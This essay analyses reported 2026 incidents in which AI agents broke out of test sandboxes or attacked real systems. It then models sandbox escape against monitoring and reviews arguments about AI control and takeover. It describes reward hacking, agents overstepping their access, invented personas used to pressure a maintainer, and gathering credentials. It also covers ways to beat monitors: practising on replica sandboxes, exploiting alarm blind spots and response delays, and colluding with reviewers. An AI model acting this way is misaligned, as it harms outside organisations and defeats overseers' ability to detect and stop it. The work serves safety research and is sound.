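Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that, a day before announcing the breach, OpenAI had described pausing a different unreleased model that escaped a sandbox and posted to a public website for sharing code. In April, Anthropic had reported a test in which an early version of Mythos Preview was instructed to escape its sandbox and message a researcher. It succeeded and then published details of its exploit without being asked, though it showed no ability to reach Anthropic's internal systems or its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

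### A connection left open

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a Claude model broke into the real systems of an outside organisation in six of 141,006 runs. The six runs made up three incidents, because four of them involved the same organisation.

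The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises in an environment built by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic had told them the exercise was a simulation and they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left that access on. When the models came across real companies, they generally assumed these were part of the exercise and attacked them using basic, well-known methods.

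The models did not have to get past a barrier, and a person with modest training could have used the same connection, so the incidents are not evidence that AI systems find flaws better than designers do. They do provide good evidence for the existence condition, because two organisations with a professional interest in security ran tests for months without noticing that the isolation was missing.

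A mathematical proof wouldn't have helped either, unless it covered the settings in use. The ten engineers could prove that their sandbox blocks all network traffic when a certain option is on, and then forget to turn that option on.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

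According to its *Incident Report*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to put pressure on the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm and stresses that no agent tried to break out of the sandbox protecting its own systems, so this wasn't an escape.

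Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic's July review had found only one run in which the same model attacked a real system. The two organisations counted different things, and Mythos 5 carried out only some of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, but the contrast suggests that the rate of such behaviour depends heavily on the setting. Engineers therefore can't assume that a model that behaves well in one kind of test will do so in another.

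### Seeing a problem and stopping it

At OpenAI, 54 days passed between the first unintended internet access and the alert that exposed the whole affair. Staff had seen parts of it several times before then:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet | Around this time, an internal team saw disallowed internet access and messages between agents |
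| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network | Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| July 4–5 | Agents overloaded the internal service until it failed, and another alert followed | Staff took the service offline, closed the routes they knew of and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again by another route | None |
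| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual use of access rights | Staff investigated and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The June alert is the most troubling entry. The monitoring tool worked, and the people who followed up understood that OpenAI's agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and move around the network, but they let the test continue. Those in charge of the July 5 response then missed the significance of the messages. The agents could therefore continue for weeks after people first saw what they were doing.

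Anthropic took longer to notice its own incidents. The earliest of the first three happened in April, but Anthropic did not discover it until July 24, and it did not discover the January case until August. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations from its July report, and neither had detected the intrusion.

AISI did much better. Its agents' unsanctioned actions began on July 25, an alarm went off on July 28, and staff ended every run within an hour. Luck may have helped, since the alarm came from general security monitoring and not all 19 actions would have triggered it. AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran.

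OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it hadn't switched them on for these tests. It later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors already knowing what had happened. Still, a day would have been ample time to stop the agents if somebody had acted on the warning. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

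### Why the models did it

The OpenAI attack was mainly an attempt at reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. The evolved program that deleted the stored answers to its test did the same thing on a tiny scale. A model that cheats successfully in training gets the same reward as one that solves the task, so training can strengthen whatever habits led to the cheating. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack.

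Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. The agents rarely gave up, and as they spent more effort on a hopeless task, some tried increasingly risky ways to finish it.

Most agents had the right answer early on because they had worked out how to cheat. They kept going because they had read that the benchmark also checks how a model obtained its answer. Greenblatt reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how answers were obtained, so breaking into Hugging Face didn't improve the agents' scores.

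False beliefs were more important in Anthropic's incidents, and the three models involved handled the evidence differently. Mythos 5 recognised early on that its plan would be a real attack if it was on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that the setting was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. Its actions affected 15 real systems, including one at a security company that the model didn't know existed. An unreleased research model worked out that its target was real and stopped. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 also recognised that it was attacking a real company, but it carried on.

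Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two faults in the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The later diagnosis fits the evidence better, because a false belief can't fully explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing the mistake. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic is most concerned about Mythos 5's recklessness.

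AISI's agents misbehaved for mixed reasons too. Errors in the instructions led some to believe they could finish the task only by going beyond its limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

Anthropic directly tested the link between reward hacking and this kind of behaviour by training a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. The same model before that training didn't go nearly as far, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the incidents are, but another AI model simulated the outside world, and a model might act differently on real systems.

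The agents were trying to complete a task, and they looked for the answer on the internet. None of these motives involves a wish to be free. Anthropic saw no sign in its July cases of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The behaviour of some OpenAI agents was more ambiguous. They stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Many writers on AI safety expect a dangerous system to gather power because it may be useful later, though here the behaviour arose from a test and served other agents' tests.

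These accounts of motive rely largely on the models' written reasoning, which may be incomplete. In a small number of Mythos Preview's training episodes, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was considering how a grader would judge its work, although it had written nothing about this.

The motive condition is therefore easier to meet than stories about imprisoned machines suggest. If one of the ten engineers writes a test question with no solution, a persistent model may have enough motive. But this kind of motive is easier to reduce than a desire for freedom would be. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that every task can be solved, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the setting, which may be false. OpenAI is training its models to stop and report a broken task. In July, some of its agents had already refused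 to join in after reading the message board and judging the activity to be wrong.

### Safeguards switched off for testing

All three organisations had removed some of the usual protections to measure the models' full capabilities. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. OpenAI's models also lacked the standing instructions and automatic reviewer that accompany its public products, though Anthropic's had still been through safety training.

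OpenAI later found that with the instructions and supporting software from ChatGPT, a model's tendency to break into the systems around it during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. A big test can offset much of this improvement. If the same factor had applied to the 700 agents that joined the attack, up to seven would still have taken part, and one agent can be enough to find a way out and tell the others. The flaws in OpenAI's internal service would also have remained.

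### The cases against the six conditions

| Condition | OpenAI | Anthropic's three July cases | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Unknown flaws in an internal service | A connection left open by mistake | No bypass needed, since AISI allowed internet access |
| Discovery | Agents searched and found the flaws | Took almost no searching | Not needed |
| Advantage | Agents found them before the designers did | Models found the connection before anyone had checked it | Not needed |
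| Opportunity | 54 days, despite earlier sightings | Up to three months before anyone noticed | At most about three days |
| Motive | A better test score | Finishing an exercise, mostly in the belief that it was simulated | Solving a hard task |
| Sufficiency | Break-ins, but no catastrophe | Break-ins, but no catastrophe | Attempts that people blocked |

The OpenAI case is the only one of the three in which a model had to defeat a working barrier, and it met the first five conditions together. It shows that a model can escape a leading AI company's tested sandbox through flaws the company didn't know about, without being superintelligent. Before 2026, this was open to doubt.

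The incidents barely tested the sufficiency condition. Hugging Face's security staff detected the intruders and shut them out, and a maintainer rejected the code from AISI's agent, so people outside the sandbox did prevent some harm. AISI admits that the margin was narrow in several instances and depended on people being alert. But the agents were only trying to get answers to a test, so we can't tell whether the same people would have stopped a system that was trying to do as much damage as possible.

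### From these models to a superintelligent one

The incidents don't measure how well a superintelligent system would perform. The models were roughly as good as strong human experts at finding flaws, and in Anthropic's cases they didn't need to be even that good. The defences were also weaker than they could have been. Anthropic says it had largely relied on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment, and OpenAI hadn't switched on its own monitors. A superintelligent model would be far better at finding flaws but might face much stronger defences, so it could do better or worse than these models did.

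The cases also do not establish a failure rate, because companies investigate and publish the runs that went wrong more than those in which the barrier held. Anthropic examined recent tests inside its own sandboxes and found no case of a model breaking through to outside systems it was supposed to be kept from, although models did exploit several misconfigured settings. But the published incidents may be only a small part of the total. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents, though many of these could be trivial.

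More capable models may also become better behaved. In Anthropic's July cases, only the newest of the three models stopped once it identified its target as real. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents, and better behaviour may not mean lower risk. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk. The company compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places.

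The OpenAI agents were also careless in a way that a system trying to stay hidden would not be. They used the internal service so heavily that it stopped working, and the outage led to an investigation on July 5. If they had made fewer requests, that investigation might never have begun.

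## The capability and threat assumptions the claim needs

A model more careful than OpenAI's agents would weigh each attempt to escape a sandbox against the risk of being caught if it fails. Its chance of escape therefore depends on both how well people monitor it and how good it is at finding flaws in the sandbox.

### Attempts and detection

Suppose each of the model's attempts to leave the engineers' sandbox succeeds with probability *p*. When an attempt fails, somebody notices with probability *q* and ends the test. When nobody notices, the model is back where it started and tries again. If *P* is the chance that it eventually gets out, then

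*P* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*P*

and solving for *P* gives

*P* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

| Chance that one attempt succeeds (*p*) | *q* = 0.1% | *q* = 1% | *q* = 10% | *q* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| 10% | 99% | 92% | 53% | 18% |

When *p*, the model's chance of succeeding at each attempt, and *q*, the engineers' chance of noticing a failure, are both small, the model's overall chance of escape depends almost entirely on their ratio. If both rise tenfold, the overall chance hardly changes. But even if the engineers notice every failure, the model still gets one attempt, so an alarm that reacts only to failures can't reduce the chance of escape below *p*. It therefore gives little protection against a model that usually succeeds on its first attempt.

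Knowledge of the software can bring the model closer to that point. If it has a copy of the sandbox's code, it can build a replica in its own folder and attack the replica, where failures set off no alarm. If the real alarm catches one failure in ten, practice that raises *p* from 0.1% to 10% raises the model's chance of escape from 1% to 53%. Practice has limits, though, because the replica may leave out the alarm's settings or other programs on the server.

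Running many copies of the model makes no difference to the formula if the first alarm stops them all, since the attempts only happen sooner. But if each alarm stops only the copy that caused it, and each copy has a 1% chance of getting out, 100 independent copies have a 63% chance that at least one does. Copies can also share what they learn, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board, and this raises *p* for all of them.

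Delay can be just as harmful. Suppose the alarm still catches one failure in ten, but the engineers take an hour to respond, and the model makes another 1,000 attempts in that hour. If *p* is 0.1%, the model's chance of escape rises from 1% to 64%. An alarm that pauses the test automatically would avoid this. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Carlsmith calls this problem "oversight latency". He pairs it with "oversight scarcity", which means that checking every action costs too much. If engineers review one action in a thousand at random and an escape takes five suspicious actions, there is a 99.5% chance that all five go unreviewed. If an escape takes 1,000 suspicious actions, the chance that they all go unreviewed falls to 37%. Carlsmith thinks that with trustworthy automated reviewers, enough computing power could largely solve both problems.

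People can also notice something without stopping it. OpenAI's staff investigated an alert in June and let the test continue. The formula counts this as a failure nobody noticed.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula treats every attempt as a fresh roll of the same dice, which can mislead in either direction.

An average *p* of 0.1% could mean that every sandbox has the same 0.1% chance of failing on each attempt. It could also mean that one sandbox in 100 has a hole the model gets through on one attempt in ten, while the other 99 have none. With *q* at 1%, the chance of escape is 9% in the first case and 0.9% in the second, because in the second case the model can't escape from 99 of the 100 sandboxes however many times it tries.

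An average value for *q* can mislead in the same way. Suppose the alarm always catches one kind of attempt in ten and never catches the other nine. Its average detection rate is still 10%, but a model that happens to choose one of the nine can repeat it for as long as the test lasts. If *p* is 0.1% and there is no time limit, a model that picks one kind at random and keeps repeating it has a 90% chance of escape, while the formula gives 1%. The engineers therefore need to know which attempts their alarm misses, and they can learn very little about that from an average.

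A capable model also learns from its failures, so *p* should rise during the test. A superintelligent system would probably violate the assumption of a constant *p* more badly than any other. A thousand failures might teach it how the permission check works, whereas a random searcher would learn nothing from them.

### When an attempt is worth making

The odds of escape also affect whether a model tries. In Carlsmith's account, an AI goes rogue when it prefers its best rogue option to its best option for behaving well. Say the model values escape at 100, getting caught at 0 and finishing the test normally at 20. It will try only if it thinks its chance of escape is above 20%. In the table, a model with *p* at 1% sees its chance fall from 50% to 9% when *q* rises from 1% to 10%, so better monitoring would stop this model from trying.

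Engineers can also make good behaviour more attractive. If the model valued finishing the test at 60, it would need a 60% chance of escape before it tried. Carlsmith is most hopeful about such rewards for weaker systems, because a superintelligence with an easy route to power could take more than anyone offered it.

This reasoning applies only to a system that weighs risks and benefits before acting. Carlsmith's earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, assumes that an AI attempting a takeover chooses rationally and judges its chances fairly well. OpenAI's agents didn't meet that standard, because they broke into another company even though it didn't improve their scores. A superintelligent model would presumably weigh risks and benefits better and so be easier to deter. But it would act on its own estimate of its chances, which might take into account a security flaw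 the engineers don't know about.

### Who the designers are

The claim that a superintelligent system would beat its human designers could mean very different things, depending on whether the designers work without AI, with weaker AI tools, or with tools as strong as the system itself.

The comparative claim needs hardly any argument if the human designers work alone. Existing models already find flaws about as well as the best individual experts, and much faster. Some writers go further and make the claim true by definition. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) includes a passage that calls superhuman intelligences "by definition capable of escaping any artificial constraints created by human designers". On that definition, a system that couldn't get off a server with no network hardware wouldn't count as superhuman, however intelligent it was. This doesn't help the ten engineers, who want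 to know whether the model in front of them can get out.

Weaker AI can improve designers' chances, because recognising an attack is usually easier than inventing one. Suppose a weaker model reviews everything the stronger one does and has an independent one-in-ten chance of recognising each hostile step. A 32-step attack, like the one on the AI Security Institute's practice network, would get past it about 3% of the time. Carlsmith also points out that even for a superintelligence, it matters how its hacking skill compares with the combined efforts of many weaker systems that are themselves better than people.

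This calculation assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent, but they may not be. Carlsmith considers "superhuman strategies" the central difficulty in restricting what an AI can do. These are plans that people couldn't have come up with, or couldn't recognise as dangerous while the AI was carrying them out. If the weaker reviewer doesn't understand the plan, it may miss all 32 steps for the same reason.

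### Assistants as strong as the model

An equally strong AI assistant would solve the problem of understanding, but the engineers would then have to trust it. Carlsmith calls an AI's work "trusted" if people can safely assume the AI isn't scheming against their safety efforts. Work from very weak models qualifies because they aren't capable of scheming. Work from another copy of the sandboxed model doesn't qualify, because whatever makes the original dangerous is probably in the copy too.

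How much this matters depends on what the assistant produces:

| What the assistant hands over | How the engineers can check it | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw with a working exploit | Run the exploit on a spare machine | That the machine is well isolated |
| A patch | Test it and have other tools read it | That it adds no hidden flaw |
| A report that no flaws remain | They can't | The assistant's honesty and effort |
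| A proof that the sandbox meets its specification | Run it through several independent checkers | The specification, the proof's assumptions and the checkers |

Proof is most valuable here because it replaces an assurance that nobody can check. The engineers should still write the specification themselves, or at least not leave it to the system that writes the proof.

Proofs do little for monitoring, however. It takes judgement to tell whether a strange series of file requests is the start of an attack, and an assistant that wanted to help the model could approve them. Carlsmith lists some ways to make such collusion harder. Engineers can limit communication between the two systems, reword the model's outputs before the assistant reads them in case they contain hidden messages, and plant fake attacks to see whether the assistant reports them.

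Planted attacks could work well because they would probably catch a dishonest reviewer that approves even a small share of attacks. If it lets through one in ten at random, its chance of passing 100 planted tests without a mistake is about 0.003%. But if it can distinguish planted attacks from real ones, it will report every planted attack and approve the real one. A superintelligent reviewer might well be able to do this. Carlsmith calls relying on untrusted AI at that level "an extremely dicey game", because the engineers would need superhuman help to prevent superhuman collusion.

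Carlsmith expects that hardening an environment against a superintelligence will take superhuman ability of some kind. A stronger hypothesis, which he finds worryingly plausible but not obvious, is that only one superintelligent agent could keep another from being able to take over. If it is true, the defending agents could take over by cooperating with the system they are supposed to restrain. But the superhuman work might instead come from narrower systems, or from many weaker ones that people have organised well.

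The hypothesis is more convincing for defending the whole world than for securing one sandbox. A missing network cable stops a model from using the company's network even though the cable isn't an agent, and a small proof checker can reject a false proof from a far more capable author. Defending every hospital, bank and power station against an AI that has already escaped is a much bigger job, with no specification and no time limit, and it is harder to see who could do it without similarly capable help.

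### Is there a threshold?

If weak models are easy to contain and superintelligent ones are not, there might be a level of capability at which containment stops working. In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) looked for that level by comparing a confined AI to a nuclear reactor, which operators keep running steadily, well short of an explosion. (A treacherous turn is when an AI that has been cooperating starts to work against its owners.) Turchin suggests running AI at about the level of ten people working together, and estimates that anything above the level of 1,000 people could break most defences. He calls the figure of ten a "rather intuitive bet", based on how many people one boss usually manages.

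His arithmetic is more useful than these two numbers. He lists about 30 safety measures and supposes that each fails 90% of the time. If they fail independently, all 30 fail together only 4% of the time, so many weak defences can combine into a strong one. But if the AI improves until each measure fails 99% of the time, the chance that all of them fail rises to 74%. Engineers who tested any single measure would see a poor defence get slightly worse, while the system as a whole went from fairly safe to unsafe. Defences that share an operating system or a team of operators would also fail together more often than independent ones, even against a weaker AI.

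Turchin also argues for using the most capable systems rarely. If each use carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disastrous error, the chance of getting through 1,000 uses without one is about 90%. Companies now run their models far more often than that. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs, in which the same error rate would produce about 14 such errors. Turchin concludes that any containment will eventually fail and that containment suits human-level AI better than superintelligence.

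A capability level measured in people is also a poor guide to whether a model could escape a particular sandbox. A model might be worth five people at running a business and 5,000 at finding flaws in software, and only the second number matters for getting past the permission check. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity is more useful because it describes what a model can do against a particular kind of target. When a model reaches that level, as GPT-6 Astra did, the ten engineers know that ordinary hardened software is no longer enough to contain it, but not whether a verified sandbox on a disconnected server would be.

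In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor write of artificial general intelligence that "there is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". They mean effects on society, but a single server can still change suddenly from secure to insecure when a model becomes able to find its last remaining vulnerability.

The incidents of 2026 also suggest that each constraint has its own threshold:

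| Constraint | Ability a bypass would need | Is superintelligence necessary? | Conditions that remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless isolation, such as a connection left open | That of a person with modest training | No | Opportunity, motive, sufficiency |
| Ordinary software that people maintain and patch | About that of a strong human expert, with time to search | No | Advantage, opportunity, motive, sufficiency |
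| Small verified software with AI-assisted defenders | Finding a false assumption that the defenders' best tools missed | Perhaps, unless the defenders make a mistake | All six |
| Layered constraints that also use hardware and human approval | Defeating several unrelated barriers before anyone responds | Perhaps, and it may not be enough | All six |

Anthropic's July cases belong in the first row and OpenAI's escape in the second. In both rows, a system well below superintelligence can already get out, so the argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. The system's advantage over designers is uncertain in the second row only because designers now have similar tools and may search for ways out first.

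The word "superintelligent" matters most in the last two rows, where there is the least evidence. The closest test of verified software is probably the attack on lean-zip, whose verified code held up, but the attacking agent was far from superintelligent. A much stronger agent might notice something about the processor that no person or current tool has noticed, or there might be nothing to notice. More tests with today's models would make the defenders' assumptions more reliable, but they can't show which of these is true.

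Designers can't always choose which row their constraints fall in. The ten engineers can use a small sandbox on a disconnected server for a four-hour test. But if the company then wants the model to answer email, browse the web and write code for customers, most of the constraints on the model move back to the second row.

### The case that control is impossible

Aguirre's *Control Inversion* argues that people could not meaningfully control a superintelligence. Meaningful control, in the paper's sense, requires that people be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

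Aguirre argues that control is a contest against a faster and more strategic opponent, which people would lose whatever restrictions they started with. Aguirre also argues that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would think too fast and too deeply for people to control it meaningfully. The paper's example is a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the speed of the company, and so has about a week to read reports, make decisions and check the results while the company goes through a year.

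This is a strong argument about supervising a system that makes important decisions all day, since the executive would have to approve most of them without understanding them. It is weaker against a sandbox, because a permission check doesn't depend on understanding the model's plans and runs at computer speed. A sandbox is also meant to meet only two of the five requirements, limits on behaviour and emergency shutdown. A company could therefore contain a model for an afternoon without having control over it in Aguirre's full sense.

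Aguirre's remaining argument, which applies more directly to the engineers, is that competition and economic pressure push companies to delegate more to their AI systems and spend less on restraining them. The isolation failures of 2026 are consistent with this, since both companies could have used stronger defences. Aguirre grants that developers might in theory reach controlled superintelligence by building formally verified systems with extreme care and expanding them gradually, but he thinks this would take an almost complete reversal of current priorities. On this reading, his disagreement with the supporters of verification is mostly about what companies will actually do.

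### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the argument by proposing to split intelligence into "distinct underlying concepts, capability and power" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). A model's capability is what it can do in principle, while its power also depends on its situation. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, counts money as an example of power because its owner can use it for many different goals. A model that has just left a sandbox may be extremely capable but have no money, accounts or computer of its own.

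In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish argues that the disagreement is mainly about whether more capable systems automatically become more powerful. People who expect superintelligence tend to see this as nearly inevitable and focus on keeping control of the system. Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume it, and look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describes a long causal chain between gains in capability and effects on society, with benefits and risks appearing when people deploy AI.

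The 2026 incidents count against that last point. OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face and had not deployed them. For cyberattacks, at least, a capable model can cause harm in few steps, because the internet already connects its server to its targets.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's broader distinction still holds despite this objection, and they don't rely on AI staying weak. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended ones, such as producing research that expert reviewers accept.

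If they are right, escape and catastrophe require skills that are developing at different rates. Getting out of a sandbox is easy to check, since an exploit either works or doesn't, and models can practise it millions of times. Gaining lasting power over people who are trying to prevent it is far more open-ended. Their view therefore gives good reason to expect the comparative claim to come true well before the catastrophic one. A superintelligence would by definition be good at both, so the chasm is a reason to expect a delay rather than a permanent barrier.

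Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who assume superintelligence would be "all powerful". They want society to rely on a range of defences, above all resilience, which they call the most neglected. For software, resilience could mean backups that an intruder can't reach and companies that can keep working while their systems are down. These measures would limit the harm from an escape but wouldn't strengthen the sandbox.

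### What sufficiency adds

After an escape, what matters most is whether people can still switch the model off. An agent can attack other companies while its weights remain on its developer's server, and cutting the power to that server will stop it. If it copies itself to computers that nobody is watching, cutting the power to the original server will no longer be enough. Copying a one-terabyte model would take decades through a slow covert channel, but could take a little over two hours through an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second.

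Gruetzemacher (2026) uses this difference to classify such emergencies, separating cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. Costly cases call for actively containing and neutralising the AI, with automatic circuit breakers for accidents. In impossible cases, the only option is to reduce beforehand what an AI could attack. The catastrophic claim is usually about the impossible kind, whereas the incidents of 2026 were far less serious than even the costly kind.

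Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even extensive discussions of loss of control fail to establish first what control is. The term can cover anything from a narrow loss, such as a company being unable to stop its model from reading one folder, to a much wider one, such as a government being unable to stop a model from running the country's power grid. Evidence of the first is a poor guide to the probability of the second.

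Even an AI with great power might not use it against people. Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will gain substantial power and asks whether human disempowerment would follow. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that such an AGI probably wouldn't wipe out or subjugate humanity. Powerful groups that exist side by side often settle into other arrangements, including cooperation. The comparison depends on people keeping enough power to be worth cooperating with, which is much less certain if one side is superintelligent.

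A low chance of catastrophe per escape is also less reassuring if escapes are common. If one escape in 1,000 led to disaster, 200 escapes would carry an 18% risk of disaster. Companies learn from harmless escapes, so later ones should be less dangerous, unless the models improve faster than the defences.

A catastrophe might happen without an escape. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* describes a route in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems are better, cheaper or faster, until people no longer determine what happens. Its main counterargument is that owning software far better than they are at some task hasn't generally disempowered people so far. But most of that software did one job and had no plans of its own. If this route is real, strengthening the ten engineers' sandbox would do little to prevent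 it, because the company itself would take the model out once the tests were over.
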